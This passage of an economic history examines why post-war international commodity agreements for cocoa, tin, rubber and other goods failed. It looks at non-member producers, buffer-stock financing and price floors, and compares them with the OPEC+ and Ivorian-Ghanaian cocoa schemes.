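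Negotiators could not have satisfied both countries by changing the automatic cuts. Removing them would have met Côte d'Ivoire's objection but made the agreement even less attractive to the United States, and larger cuts would have had the opposite effect. A lower initial price with no automatic cuts might have been a compromise, but producers had already tried to raise the price range in three agreements.

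### How the treaty took effect in August 1981

The treaty needed ratification or provisional acceptance by at least five exporting countries with 80 percent of listed exports, and by importers with 70 percent of listed imports. Unlike the tin agreement, it did not set lower percentages for provisional entry. The actual coverage comes from the French bill:

| | Required | Highest possible without the largest absentee | Actual |
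|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 80% | 77.5% without Côte d'Ivoire | 72% |
| Imports | 70% | 77.5% without the United States | 61% |

Côte d'Ivoire's refusal alone was enough to keep exporters below the threshold, but the American refusal was not enough to do the same for importers. Other importers that had not joined accounted for roughly 16 percent of imports. They included Japan, Canada and Australia, although the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975* (1975) lists all three as members. It also lists Côte d'Ivoire, so the country's refusal in 1980 was a decision not to renew its membership.

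Under the thresholds alone, then, Côte d'Ivoire could have prevented the cocoa treaty from taking effect. But the treaty, like the tin treaty, let the governments that had accepted it put it into force among themselves if the thresholds were missed. Those governments met in Geneva on 29 and 30 June 1981, without Côte d'Ivoire or the United States, and decided to go ahead. Some European Community governments were still reluctant, and France helped persuade them. The agreement took effect provisionally on 1 August.

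The fallback clause prevented one exporter from blocking everyone else, but it left the remaining members with all 2,000 votes. Exporters shared 100 of their 1,000 votes equally and divided the other 900 by export share. Ghana would have received about 237 of those 900 if every listed exporter had joined. With only 72 percent of exports covered, it would have received about 329, before the treaty's cap reduced its total to 300.

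In February 1982 the French government told its parliament that this coverage should allow the agreement to work satisfactorily. Cocoa prices had by then been falling for about eighteen months.

### A buffer stock with too little money

Staying out gave Côte d'Ivoire less of an advantage than it had given the Dutch rubber growers or the Brazilian tin miners, because the 1980 agreement had no quotas. Members were not cutting their exports, so Côte d'Ivoire could not take over their sales. If the buffer stock raised the price, members and outsiders could both produce more, and the size of the surplus would depend much less on who belonged.

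Côte d'Ivoire still paid something toward the stock. Members collected the levy of one cent a pound once on any given cocoa, when a member first exported it or first imported it from a non-member. Ivorian beans therefore carried the levy when shipped to West Germany but not when shipped to the United States.

The levy came to about $22 a tonne, while a tonne of cocoa at 110 cents a pound cost about $2,425. The levy on members' exports would have raised roughly $18 million a year, or about $24 million if all Ivorian cocoa had gone to member countries. These amounts would have bought only 7,500 to 10,000 tonnes a year. Filling the stock at 110 cents would have cost about $606 million.

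The new agreement also inherited the money from the first two. The Commonwealth Secretariat put the levy's annual income at $26 million in 1977. Four more years at that rate would have raised the fund from $110 million to about $214 million before interest, enough to buy about 88,000 tonnes of cocoa at 110 cents a pound.

The surplus was larger, at about 135,000 tonnes in 1981–82 according to Herrmann, Burger and Smit's *International Cocoa Agreements*. The price stayed below 110 cents throughout. By this estimate, the fund would have run out during the first year with about a third of the surplus still unsold. Interest on the fund and purchases at lower prices might have let it buy a little more, perhaps the 100,000 tonnes that triggered the first price cut. Herrmann and colleagues call 110 cents the "initial" intervention price, which suggests that members later lowered it.

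The stock could borrow from banks against its cocoa, but the levy could not support much debt. At 15 percent interest, for example, a $100 million loan would have cost $15 million a year, which was most of the levy income from members' exports.

The absence of these countries explains very little of this shortage. Non-members supplied 28 percent of exports, or about 324,000 tonnes at the treaty's averages. Even if the levy was charged on none of that cocoa, collecting it on every tonne would have raised only about $7 million more a year, enough to buy fewer than 3,000 tonnes. American membership would have extended the levy only to cocoa that the United States bought from non-members, because the levy was already charged on members' exports to the United States.

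American support could have mattered more if it had included additional money. The council was required by the treaty to consider further financing about a year after the treaty took effect. Buying the remaining 47,000 tonnes of the 1981–82 surplus at 110 cents a pound would have cost about $114 million, which the United States could have afforded. But it is hard to see why it would have paid to defend a price it considered too high.

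Herrmann and colleagues attribute the worsening balance in 1981–82 to the recession, a strong dollar and high interest rates. The strong dollar made a price floor set in US cents more expensive for European buyers, as it did in the tin market. Côte d'Ivoire and the United States could not have removed any of these pressures by joining the cocoa agreement.

### Côte d'Ivoire joins the 1986 agreement

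The 1980 agreement ended on 30 September 1986, according to *International Cocoa Agreement* (2007), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. Governments had already concluded a new treaty that July, nine months after the tin council ran out of money. The new treaty, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Internationale Cacao-overeenkomst, 1986* (1987), barred the cocoa council from borrowing and required it to tell its trading partners about the ban in every contract. The ban protected members from debts like the tin council's but made the stock more dependent on the levy.

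Côte d'Ivoire joined this agreement, but the council still suspended buffer stock purchases in mid-May 1987. By December, members had failed for the third time to agree on how to restart them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cocoa Futures Nose-Dive After Price Talks Fail*. This suggests that Côte d'Ivoire's absence was not the main problem in 1981.

On 31 August 1988 the Ivorian agriculture minister, Denis Bra Kanon, told other producers that he did not believe the cocoa organisation would survive. The Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky* reports that New York cocoa futures fell that day to a 12-year low of $1,220 a tonne. That was about 55 cents a pound, half the price at which buying had begun under the 1980 agreement.

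Côte d'Ivoire, which produced 29 percent of the world's cocoa in 1987, owed about $48 million in levies. At the August 1988 price, that would have bought about 39,000 tonnes of cocoa, which would have helped but not absorbed a surplus like that of 1981–82. Other producers were also reluctant to pay, and an analyst quoted by the newspaper asked how the organisation could support the price without cash.

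Côte d'Ivoire's entry may even have reduced the stock's income. Under the 1980 rules, member countries collected the levy on cocoa they imported from non-members, including Côte d'Ivoire, while exporting members collected it on their own exports. If the 1986 agreement kept these rules, Côte d'Ivoire's entry replaced a levy that other members' customs officers could enforce with one that depended on the Ivorian government.

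That government also tried to support the price by holding back its beans, hoping to sell them later for more. This also left it with less export income to pay the levy from. The price fell anyway, probably because traders knew that Côte d'Ivoire would eventually have to sell the beans and expected another surplus in the year beginning that October.

Côte d'Ivoire's entry is an imperfect test of its importance. The council could no longer borrow, the United States was still outside, and several more years of large crops may have made the market harder to support than in 1981. Côte d'Ivoire might also have helped more if it had joined earlier and paid. But its entry brought more than a quarter of world production into the agreement without solving the shortage of money or the disagreement over price.

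### Surplus cocoa and Malaysia's growth

The Los Angeles Times' *Cocoa Prices Fall to 12-Year Low*, published in September 1988, attributes the surplus largely to new plantings and a saturated market in rich countries. Cocoa trees take several years to bear, so prices of nearly $2 a pound in 1977 probably encouraged some of the plantings whose cocoa reached the market in the 1980s. The agreement did not help raise the price to that level, which was more than twice the agreement's ceiling.

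Malaysia stayed outside and increased its production. Its costs were low, and its exports almost doubled, from 13,900 tonnes in 1975–76 to 27,200 tonnes in 1978–79. These exports were too small to explain the failure of 1981–82, when the surplus was about five times their 1978–79 level. If they had kept growing at the same rate, they would have reached about 200,000 tonnes by 1987–88. That continued growth is only an assumption, but it shows how Malaysia could have gone from a minor non-member to a serious problem within two agreements.

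The 1980 agreement put no limit on exports, so joining would not necessarily have slowed Malaysia's expansion. The Malaysian government would have had to pay the levy to support a price that helped higher-cost producers compete with its own growers, and with low costs and expanding production, it had little reason to want that. Côte d'Ivoire had also increased its exports by more than 110,000 tonnes between 1975–76 and 1978–79, and it was a member for much of that time. A rule restricting planting could have addressed both countries' expansion, but each exporting member decided for itself whether to adjust production.

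The American absence therefore mattered most for the price. If every listed importer had joined the 1980 agreement, the United States would have had about 200 of the importers' votes and would presumably have pressed for a lower floor price. This would have made the fund last longer and encouraged less production. But 200 votes were too few to block a two-thirds decision without allies, and producers might have rejected an agreement on American terms.

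In September 1988 the organisation's 17 producing and 20 consuming members held two weeks of talks but could not agree on what price to defend. The 1986 agreement formally lasted until 1993.

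## After 1985: producer schemes and the outsiders they tried to recruit

While cocoa exporters and importers argued over what price to defend, tin producers were trying to act without importers. In June 1982 Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia announced plans to form a producers' pact and invite others to join. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Asian tin nations forming producers' pact* (1982) put the three countries' share of world production at more than two-thirds, but United Nations figures suggest it was about half. The pact became the Association of Tin Producing Countries, founded in 1983. Its members also included Bolivia, Australia, Nigeria and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo).

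The association began limiting its members' exports in March 1987 to reduce the stocks of tin left over from the 1985 collapse. It relied on these limits alone and had no floor price to defend, so it could not run up debts as the tin council had. But it also had no importing members whose customs officers could turn away tin sold outside the limits.

Importers showed little interest in coming back. In April 1989 a United Nations conference agreed terms for a tin study group, which needed countries with 70 percent of world tin trade to join. According to *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the countries that had accepted accounted for only 37 percent and did not include the two largest importers, the United States and Japan.

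### The recovery of 1987–89

The association's seven original members mined just over 70 percent of the world's tin in 1980. By 1987 they mined about half, while Brazil and China, both outside the association, together mined about 30 percent.

At first the limits seemed to work. Stocks fell from 73,000 tonnes at the start of the scheme to about 45,000 in August 1988. Traders quoted that month in the Los Angeles Times' *Tin Prices Enjoy Recovery in Asia* gave the limits most of the credit for rising prices. The monthly average price rose from $5,485 a tonne in June 1986 to $10,297 in April 1989.

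The limits probably deserve less credit than the traders gave them. The Northern Miner's *Tin price shows steady strength after cartel's collapse* reports that consumption already exceeded supply in 1986, before the scheme began. Low prices had closed many mines and encouraged buyers to use more tin. Figures in a study by ECLAC (the UN's economic commission for Latin America) and UNCTAD (1989) show that the five largest members mined only about 2,500 tonnes less in 1987 than in 1986, while Brazil and China mined about 6,000 tonnes more.

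The limits may still have prevented a larger increase. After the crash, some producers had raised output to spread their fixed costs over more tin, and several governments had subsidised their mines. Without a joint limit, members might have done more of both as the price recovered.

Outsiders supplied most of the new tin when the price rose. World mine output grew by about 55,000 tonnes between 1987 and 1989, and roughly four-fifths of the increase came from Brazil and China. By 1989 the two countries mined about 40 percent of the world's tin. The price began a long decline that July.

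| Year | Members' export limits (tonnes) | World stocks (tonnes) | Average London price ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Scheme began in March | 73,000 in March | No London trading |
| 1988 | | 45,000 in August | No London trading |
| 1989 | | | 8,670 |
| 1990 | | About 45,000 | 6,240 |
| 1991 | Planned cut of 6% | | 5,590 |
| 1992 | 9.1% below 1991 | 31,500 in December | 6,100 |
| 1993 | | | 5,160 |
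| 1994 | 98,000, including China | 41,000 in December | 5,470 |
| 1995 | 90,600 | 25,000 in December | 6,220 |
| 1996 | 50,900 for the first half, then none | | 6,170 |

### Brazil puts off joining

Much of Brazil's new tin came from Bom Futuro, an Amazon deposit discovered in 1987. Thousands of independent miners (*garimpeiros*) moved in. They paid no taxes or social charges, so they could produce tin for less than the world average cost of about $5,800 a tonne. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* puts Brazil's illegal production in 1989 at 12,000 tonnes. Miners reportedly traded some of it to Bolivian smugglers for gold or cocaine.

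The association expected Brazil to join at its October 1990 meeting in Bolivia, but Brazil's government said it needed more time to control illegal mining. It agreed to try to cut production by 6 percent, the same percentage as members, to 39,000 tonnes. Alfredo Rojas, who led Bolivia's association of private mining companies, doubted that Brazil could control the miners. He also thought that producers needed to cut by at least 14 percent to affect the price.

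UNCTAD reports that Brazil and China cooperated with the limits although they were not members, but Thoburn (1994), in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, says their sales did much to make the scheme ineffective. Both could be true, since a government can accept a limit without being able to make its miners keep to it.

Thoburn's explanation fits 1988 and 1989 better than the next few years. Brazilian output fell from nearly 55,000 tonnes in 1989 to 21,700 in 1992, while China's hardly changed. UNCTAD attributes Brazil's fall mainly to the government's concern about environmental damage in the Amazon. It adds that Paranapanema may have realised that producing so much was against its own interests. In 1994 the company planned to mine only 7,000 tonnes, down from 16,000 in 1992. Paranapanema sold enough tin to affect the world price, so it had a reason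 to restrain its output even though Brazil was outside the association.

The price kept falling anyway, to a record low of $4,375 a tonne in October 1993. World consumption had dropped by about 35,000 tonnes between 1989 and 1992, with more than half of the drop in Eastern Europe. The United States also increased its stockpile sales from 2,145 tonnes in 1990 to 8,815 in 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tin Stockpiles Raise Concern* (1991), the association planned to send a delegation to Washington to ask the government to suspend or at least limit the sales. They continued, reaching 11,925 tonnes in fiscal 1996.

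### China joins and exceeds its quota

China joined in April 1994 and accepted an export quota of 20,000 tonnes for that year. Members' share of world mine output rose from 39 percent to about 64 percent, according to Wright's *Tin*, an annual review for the Canadian government.

The quota required China to cut its tin metal exports by about 45 percent from the 1993 level of 36,268 tonnes. But by the end of August 1994 it had exported 30,100 tonnes, about 50 percent more than its quota for the whole year. In 1995 it exported 44,400 tonnes, more than twice its quota.

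The Chinese government did try to restrain its exporters. It introduced export licences in September 1994, then issued them more selectively, and tried to stop smuggling. But as in Brazil, the association had reached an agreement with a government that could not fully control its tin sellers.

The other members then gave China a larger quota, which Wright reports as 12,500 tonnes for the first half of 1996, or 25,000 a year. This time China exported only about 10,500 tonnes. Floods and a shortage of ore may have helped to keep exports down, but the floods came in June and July, and China exported about 25,600 tonnes in the second half of the year, after the quotas had ended. The tighter export rules probably explain more of the restraint in the first half.

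By 1995 most of the other limits required little sacrifice:

| Country | Export limit for 1995 (tonnes) | Tin mined in 1995 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 30,500 | 38,400 |
| Brazil (not a member) | About 28,500 | 19,400 |
| China | 20,000 | 51,600 |
| Bolivia | 16,600 | 14,400 |
| Malaysia | 8,200 | 6,400 |
| Peru (not a member) | None | 22,300 |

Brazil's limit was well above what it mined, and it refined only 15,400 tonnes that year. (Wright also gives a limit of 20,200 tonnes for 1994, but Brazil's limit of 14,168 for the first half of 1996 fits the higher figure.) Wright notes that Brazil observed the quotas in 1995 and early 1996, which was easy with such a high limit. The scheme depended on Indonesia and China, whose industries could supply more than their quotas allowed.

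Peru had meanwhile become the next important outsider. One company, Minsur, raised the country's output from 4,800 tonnes in 1990 to 22,300 in 1995, about 12 percent of the world total. This increase of 17,500 tonnes was almost as large as China's whole quota.

Stocks fell by about 16,000 tonnes in 1995 and the price rose, but many people in the industry credited the market rather than the quotas. China exported 24,400 tonnes more than its quota that year. If it had kept to the quota, the same demand would have almost used up the world's stocks, although the price would have risen and brought out other supplies well before then. China's entry could therefore have made the scheme much more powerful if its government had been able to enforce the quota.

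In September 1995 the association decided to end the quotas after June 1996. Thailand and Australia left at the end of that year, Thailand because it had become a net importer of tin and Australia because it was committed to ending export controls. Brazil had agreed in principle to join in 1995, and then in 1996. At the end of 1996 it still intended to join, but the quotas had ended.

### The cost of recruiting an outsider late

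An outsider that has already grown can ask for a quota that reflects its current sales. In the earlier example, members restricted their sales to raise the price by 20 percent, and the outsider expanded from 40 units to 48. Suppose the members now invite the outsider to join, and everyone wants to keep the higher price. Each producer's quota will depend on which year's sales they use to set the quotas.

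| | Outsider's sales | Outsider's revenue | Members' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Outsider stays out | 48 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Outsider joins, quotas based on sales before the scheme | 37.6 | 45.1 | 67.7 |
| Outsider joins, quotas based on current sales | 48 | 57.6 | 55.2 |

If quotas are based on current sales, members regain none of the market they have lost, though stopping the outsider from growing further may still be useful to them. Paranapanema's 1986 offer to freeze its output would have had this effect. If quotas are based on sales before the scheme began, the outsider still does better by staying out, unless members can threaten it with something worse than accepting the quota.

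Members can threaten to end the scheme unless the outsider joins. The threat is believable in this example because members earn only 55.2 while the outsider stays out and would earn 60 without the scheme. The outsider would then have to choose between earning 45.1 inside the scheme and 40 with no scheme, so it should join. The Dutch faced roughly this choice over rubber in 1934. The threat is weaker against an outsider that started with only 10 units, because the restriction still raised members' revenue in that case. Members also save costs by producing less, which makes them slower to end a scheme.

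A generous quota for a latecomer also penalises the countries that joined at the start. Suppose a member and an outsider each sold 20 units before the restriction. The member then cuts its sales to about 15, while the outsider expands to 24. If the outsider's quota is based on its 24 units, the member is worse off for having cooperated, and at the next renewal it has a reason to leave, expand and return later.

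The association offered China a quota that did not allow for its recent growth. China accepted the lower figure but kept exporting at the higher level. A strict quota helps the other members only if the new member keeps to it.

### Oil: Russia joins the cuts in 2016

Oil exporters recruited outsiders more successfully. In late 2016 OPEC agreed to cut output by about 1.2 million barrels a day, and eleven countries outside it agreed to cut a further 558,000, including 300,000 from Russia. The wider group became known as OPEC+. Within OPEC, each full member has one vote rather than a share-weighted vote, and decisions other than procedural ones need unanimity, so large producers have to persuade small ones.

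Russia got better terms than Saudi Arabia. It agreed to cut 2.7 percent from its October 2016 output, a post-Soviet high of about 11.2 million barrels a day, while Saudi Arabia cut 4.6 percent. The agreement also let the non-OPEC countries count declining output from ageing fields towards their cuts, so some of them, such as Mexico, promised little beyond declines that would have happened anyway.

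Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from an average of about $44 a barrel in 2016 to $71 in 2018. Growing demand and Venezuela's falling output contributed, so the production cuts agreed in 2016 explain only part of the increase. American production, which no quota covered, grew by more than 3 million barrels a day between 2016 and 2019, nearly twice the size of those cuts. Shale producers were reducing their costs, so much of this growth would probably have happened at a lower price.

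Russia could still leave when the terms no longer suited it. In March 2020 it refused to make deeper cuts as the pandemic reduced demand. Saudi Arabia responded by raising its output, and the price collapsed. A month later the two countries agreed to cut again as part of a reduction of 9.7 million barrels a day, this time with both countries' cuts measured from the same baseline of 11 million barrels a day.

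Members that had grown also asked for larger quotas. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement until the others promised to raise its baseline from about 3.2 to 3.5 million barrels a day. Membership therefore did not settle whose growth should count toward quotas, and any member that could block a decision could reopen the question.

The United States, Canada, Brazil, Norway and Guyana produce without OPEC+ quotas. Brazil joined the group's cooperation charter in 2025 but accepted no limit on its output. In October 2025 the World Bank reported that eight OPEC+ countries had been increasing production since April, while output outside OPEC also kept growing strongly. Brent was 14 percent lower in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. Recruiting Russia had given the group more control over supply, but the group still had to choose between supporting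 the price and defending its market share.

### Cocoa: a premium without quotas

Côte d'Ivoire, which had refused to join the 1980 cocoa agreement, tried in 2019 to raise the price of cocoa with only one partner, Ghana. Together they grew about 60 percent of the world's cocoa. To raise farmers' earnings, the two countries announced a premium of $400 a tonne, the Living Income Differential, on beans from the 2020–21 crop onwards.

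Large chocolate companies publicly supported the premium, but buyers had ways of avoiding it. The price of a cocoa contract is normally the futures price plus or minus a differential for the beans' origin and quality. Suppose the futures price is $2,400 and Ghanaian beans normally earn another $100. The new $400 premium should bring their price to $2,900. If buyers insist on a $200 discount instead of the extra $100, they can pay the full premium and still get the beans for $2,600. Differentials for both countries did turn negative, which cancelled out part of the premium.

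Buyers could also get beans from the futures exchange. In late 2020 Hershey took a large amount of cocoa this way, and the two governments accused it of trying to avoid the premium. They suspended its sustainability programmes in their countries, which Hershey used to market its chocolate as responsibly sourced, and lifted the suspension within days after Hershey committed to paying. Being able to suspend the programmes gave the governments some power over a well-known brand, but it helped less when the market was weak. They had added a charge without limiting the supply of beans, so buyers could bargain the differential down when cocoa was plentiful.

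Growers elsewhere, including those in Ecuador, could sell without charging the premium of $400 a tonne. The premium is unlikely to be the main reason Ecuador's production grew in the following years. Disease and bad weather reduced the West African crop, and cocoa futures rose above $12,000 a tonne in December 2024, about thirty times the premium. The higher price gave outsiders a far stronger reason to plant than the premium had, and trees planted in response will take several years to bear fruit.

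## How economists explained the failures, 1986–2025

After the tin council ran out of money in October 1985, economists disagreed about why commodity agreements kept failing. Some blamed the countries that had stayed out. Others thought members had set prices too high, and that this had caused the outsiders' growth. Still others stressed members' conduct, such as cheating, paying too little or losing interest. Each diagnosis implies a different remedy. Recruiting Brazil might have rescued the tin agreement if missing members were its only problem, but would have helped much less if its floor price was unaffordable.

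### Too few members or too high a price

Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, concluded that a commodity agreement can survive only if it sets realistic prices and controls a high proportion of production. He also thought that volatile capital flows and the diversification of developing economies had made agreements harder to maintain, and perhaps less important.

Prest's two conditions depend on each other, because the price members can support depends on how much outsiders will sell at that price. In the earlier residual-demand example, a 20 percent price rise paid off for members with 90 percent of world sales but not for members with 60 percent. "The floor was too high" and "too few countries belonged" may therefore be descriptions of the same problem.

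The two explanations imply different outcomes if only one thing changes. In 1982, when the tin council made most of its purchases, a lower price floor would have helped it much more than Brazilian membership.

The World Bank attributes the failures more to price than to membership. Its October 2025 review describes a "central contradiction" in commodity agreements. When members succeed in raising the price, outsiders have a reason to produce more, the members' own exporters have a reason to exceed their quotas, and buyers have a reason to find substitutes. A buffer stock used to resist these pressures eventually fills up or runs out. The Climate Leadership Council's *Reviving Plurilateral Trade Agreements for the Critical Mineral Era* similarly attributes the failure in tin to a surge in non-member supply together with rigid price support.

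Brazilian coffee fits the World Bank's argument well. Brazil grew more than 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905, so a single government held a larger share of the market than most later agreements did. Higher prices encouraged planting elsewhere, and Brazil's share had fallen to 55 percent by 1940. British rubber lost market share in much the same way in the 1920s.

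The argument fits other cases less well. The European Community subsidised its sugar exports for domestic reasons, and Brazil could mine tin profitably at prices that closed mines elsewhere. Growth in outsiders' production also doesn't always end a scheme. India, Ceylon and the Dutch East Indies restricted tea exports from 1933, and the London tea auction helped enforce the limits. Production grew in China and Japan, which had not joined, but the scheme lasted until 1947, by which time rising postwar demand had lifted prices anyway.

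### Gilbert on the loss of belief

Gilbert's *International commodity control*, a 1995 World Bank paper, put more weight on whether governments were still willing to repair their agreements. He argued that market intervention had always created problems, but that in earlier decades producers worked through some of them because they believed stabilisation would make them better off. After the tin agreement collapsed, the belief that stabilisation could not work made producers less willing to settle their disputes and importing governments more suspicious that the agreements were in no one's interest. In 1996 Gilbert published what he called an obituary notice for the agreements.

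Gilbert connected this loss of belief to changes within producing countries. Governments had once controlled exports through central marketing boards, which made it relatively easy to divide up a quota. By the 1990s they were encouraging competition and efficiency instead. Traders could also use futures markets to protect themselves against price changes, so governments found it harder to justify intervening.

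FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, similarly says that the tin arrangement collapsed dramatically, while those for coffee, cocoa and natural rubber lapsed because members no longer supported them. In its main text, the World Bank blames Viet Nam for the end of the coffee quotas, but its summary table also lists disagreements among members as a cause.

The timing supports only part of Gilbert's account. The wheat agreement's price provisions ended in 1971 and the sugar agreement's in 1984, so tin's collapse can't explain either. Governments still agreed on a new cocoa treaty in 1986 and new rubber treaties in 1987 and 1995, though with more cautious terms. The 1986 cocoa treaty banned borrowing, and the 1987 rubber treaty dropped its predecessor's provision for loans.

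Cheating is hard to explain by any single cause. The World Bank attributes quota violations to high prices, since each extra tonne then earns more. But China far exceeded its tin quota in 1994, soon after the price had reached a record low, so high prices can't be the only cause.

### What the World Bank's 65 percent measures

The World Bank reports that members of the post-war agreements accounted for about 65 percent of world production on average, except in wheat, where the share was about 20 percent. The figures draw on Baffes, Nagle and Streifel (2025), in *International Commodity Agreements and Cartels*. The Bank's chart has one bar per commodity, described only as production shares "during periods of agreement". It does not give separate figures for the beginning and end of an agreement or explain how the average treats countries that joined or left partway through.

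An average can hide the change that matters most. The tin council's share of world production fell from 74 to 52 percent, but the midpoint, 63 percent, looks ordinary beside the Bank's average.

The wheat figure has a different problem, because most countries eat much of the wheat they grow. Suppose the world harvest is 100 units and countries trade 20. Exporting members grow 20, eat 4 and export 16. They account for 20 percent of world production but 80 percent of exports. The Bank also doesn't say whether it counted wheat grown in the agreement's 36 importing countries, though such a low figure suggests it left out most of that wheat.

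Members' share of exports overstates their control, however, when outsiders grow a lot for their own use and could sell some of it abroad. In the same example, outsiders grow 80 units and export 4. If their harvest rises by 5 percent and they export the extra 4 units, their exports double.

The Bank also compares the average size of yearly price changes with and without an agreement. Under agreements, prices moved less for wheat and tin, more for sugar, and about the same for coffee, cocoa and rubber. On these figures, the commodity with by far the lowest coverage was one of only two whose prices moved less under an agreement.

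This is weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter. The wheat agreement's price controls ended just before the commodity boom of the 1970s, so it avoided some of the most turbulent years. In tin, much of the restraint on prices came from sales from the American stockpile. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with a later paper by the same economists. *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements* (Baffes, Nagle and Streifel, 2026) says that the non-oil agreements often amplified price volatility, but in the Bank's 2025 comparison only sugar was clearly more volatile under an agreement.

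### Comparing the agreements

The table gives members' share of exports, imports or production where figures exist. These three measures are not comparable, so each entry is labelled with the one it uses.

| Agreement | Coverage at start | Coverage at or near end | Main outsiders | Main instrument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1949–71 | 86% of imports (1949–53) | 58% of imports (1956–59); no later figure | Argentina and Britain in the 1950s | Guaranteed purchases and sales | Price within range in the 1950s, below the minimum in the late 1960s |
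| Coffee, 1962–89 | About 95% of exports | 95–99% of exports (1980s) | Soviet Union and other importers | Export quotas | Raised prices; members suspended the quotas |
| Sugar, 1978–84 | At most 81% of free-market exports (1978–79) | At most 66% of free-market exports (projected, 1981–82) | European Community | Export quotas and national stocks | Price outside the range for 48 of the first 60 months |
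| Cocoa, 1981–86 | 72% of exports | No figure | Côte d'Ivoire, United States, Malaysia | Buffer stock | Too little money to support the price |
| Cocoa, 1986–93 | No figure | No figure | United States, Malaysia | Buffer stock | Suspended purchases in 1987 |
| Tin, 1982–85 | 74% of production (1980) | 52% of production (1984) | Brazil, Bolivia, China, United States | Buffer stock and export quotas | Insolvent |
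| Natural rubber, 1980–99 | About 95% of exports | 94% of exports (1987 agreement); no figure for 1999 | No large exporter until Thailand and Malaysia left | Buffer stock | Held its floor in the early 1980s; ended after producers withdrew |

The sugar percentages are upper limits because they subtract only the Community's share, and other outsiders also exported.

The coffee and rubber agreements had the highest coverage, and their members had more influence over prices than those of the sugar, cocoa and late tin agreements. This supports Prest's view that coverage matters. But both agreements ended when their members could no longer agree, while few exporters were outside. Wheat doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since its price stayed within the agreement's range in the 1950s while coverage was falling.

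The most useful comparison is between the rubber, tin and cocoa agreements in the early 1980s. All three used buffer stocks and faced the same recession, but only the rubber agreement held its price floor without running out of money.

### Natural rubber, 1979–99

Governments concluded the first post-war rubber agreement in October 1979, and it took effect a year later. According to UNCTAD's *Evaluation of the International Natural Rubber Agreements of 1979, 1987 and 1995* (1997), the 1979 agreement's seven exporting members accounted for about 95 percent of world exports, and its importing members for three-quarters of world imports. Under the 1987 agreement, the shares were 94 and 69 percent.

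The agreement used a buffer stock and had no export quotas. The stock could hold up to 550,000 tonnes, made up of 400,000 tonnes of normal stock and a reserve of 150,000. Exporters and importers each paid half the cost. UNCTAD says this was the first commodity agreement in which governments paid for the stock directly in cash, although members could borrow for their part of the reserve until 1987.

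The manager bought and sold based on a reference price, at first 210 Malaysian/Singapore cents a kilo, a unit that combined the two countries' currencies. He could buy when the market price was more than 15 percent below the reference price (under 178.5 cents) and had to buy when it was 20 percent below (168 cents). He could sell above 241.5 cents and had to sell at 252.

At each regular review, initially every 18 months, the reference price fell by 5 percent if the market price over the previous six months had averaged less than the level at which the manager could start buying. A first cut would have lowered the reference price from 210 to 199.5 cents, and the price at which the manager had to buy from 168 to 159.6 cents. The reference price could also change by 3 percent after the manager had bought or sold 300,000 tonnes. Rises worked the same way in reverse. The price at which the manager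 had to buy could not go below a fixed limit of 150 cents.

Under the 1979 rubber agreement, the council could choose a different percentage for an automatic cut. From 1987 it could only choose a larger one, so exporters could no longer block or shrink the cut. In the tin council, Malaysia had been able to prevent any lowering of the floor price. The rubber agreement therefore had a safeguard against a floor price set too high, which the tin agreement lacked, in addition to higher coverage.

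Despite the recession, the market price of rubber had not fallen by 1985 below the level at which the manager had to buy. Importing countries credited high participation, enough money and a price range that matched market conditions. Because these advantages were all present at once, rubber's experience doesn't show how much participation contributed on its own. Importers also had an interest in praising an agreement whose prices suited them.

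Exporters were less satisfied, because the flexible range kept the stock solvent partly by keeping prices below what they wanted. When members met to renegotiate in 1985, producers said that inflation had raised their costs and that the price was too low to encourage replanting. They wanted a much higher reference price, a narrower range, and rules that took production costs into account. But when the 1987 agreement took effect, the reference price was 201.66 cents, about 4 percent lower than in 1980. Exporters asked for higher prices again in 1994.

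The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 then exposed a weakness in the price rule. The World Bank explains that falling Asian currencies raised the price of rubber in those currencies, which triggered sales from the stock even though demand was weak. Suppose rubber costs 84 US cents a kilo and a dollar buys 2.5 units of the agreement's currency, so the agreement's price is 210. If the dollar price falls to 71 cents while the exchange rate rises to 3.75 units per dollar, the agreement's price rises to about 266, and the manager must sell even though rubber has become cheaper in dollars.

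Thailand was by then the world's largest rubber producer. Farmers Weekly's *Thai withdrawal threat to INRO* (1998) put its share at more than 30 percent of world production and warned that its departure would be fatal to the rubber organisation. Malaysia's output had fallen to 580,000 tonnes in 1997, probably about 8 percent of the world total, so the two countries together produced nearly two-fifths of the world's rubber.

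Thailand and Malaysia left the international rubber agreement because its organisation did not support the price when rubber fell to a 30-year low in early 1999, according to Farmers Weekly's *Thailand, Malaysia in rubber pact* (1999). Sri Lanka also left. Farmers Weekly's *Thai withdrawal ends rubber pact* (1999) reports that the remaining members ended the agreement on 13 October 1999 because some of the main producers wanted the organisation to set prices, although its job was to steady them around the market trend.

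An earlier World Bank article gives a different reason, that the organisation could no longer maintain its buffer stock after demand collapsed. But the stock held only about 140,000 tonnes in October 1999. UNCTAD describes the main features of the 1995 agreement as much the same as before, so the limit was probably still 550,000 tonnes and the stock only a quarter full. The organisation may have been short of cash, but it had not reached the limit on its stock. The stock had also grown from about 30,000 tonnes in July 1998, so the manager had been buying, though not enough to satisfy the producers.

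The World Bank's 2025 review states in its text that the agreement stabilised prices, but its summary table states that it did not. The agreement worked well in its early years but ended with the price at its lowest in decades, so whether it stabilised prices depends partly on the years considered.

Outsiders had almost nothing to do with this failure, since they supplied only about 5 or 6 percent of world exports when UNCTAD measured their share. Thailand and Malaysia left because they were unhappy with the agreement. Someone who looked only at membership in late 1999 would see low coverage and might mistake it for the cause.

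The two countries wanted tighter control of supply. Farmers Weekly's *Rubber agreements about to end* (1998) reports that they planned to keep supply below demand through an association of producers with about 80 percent of world production. Gilbert had warned in 1995 that rich countries might have to choose between commodity agreements and producer cartels in which they had no say.

### Why these cases cannot set a minimum share

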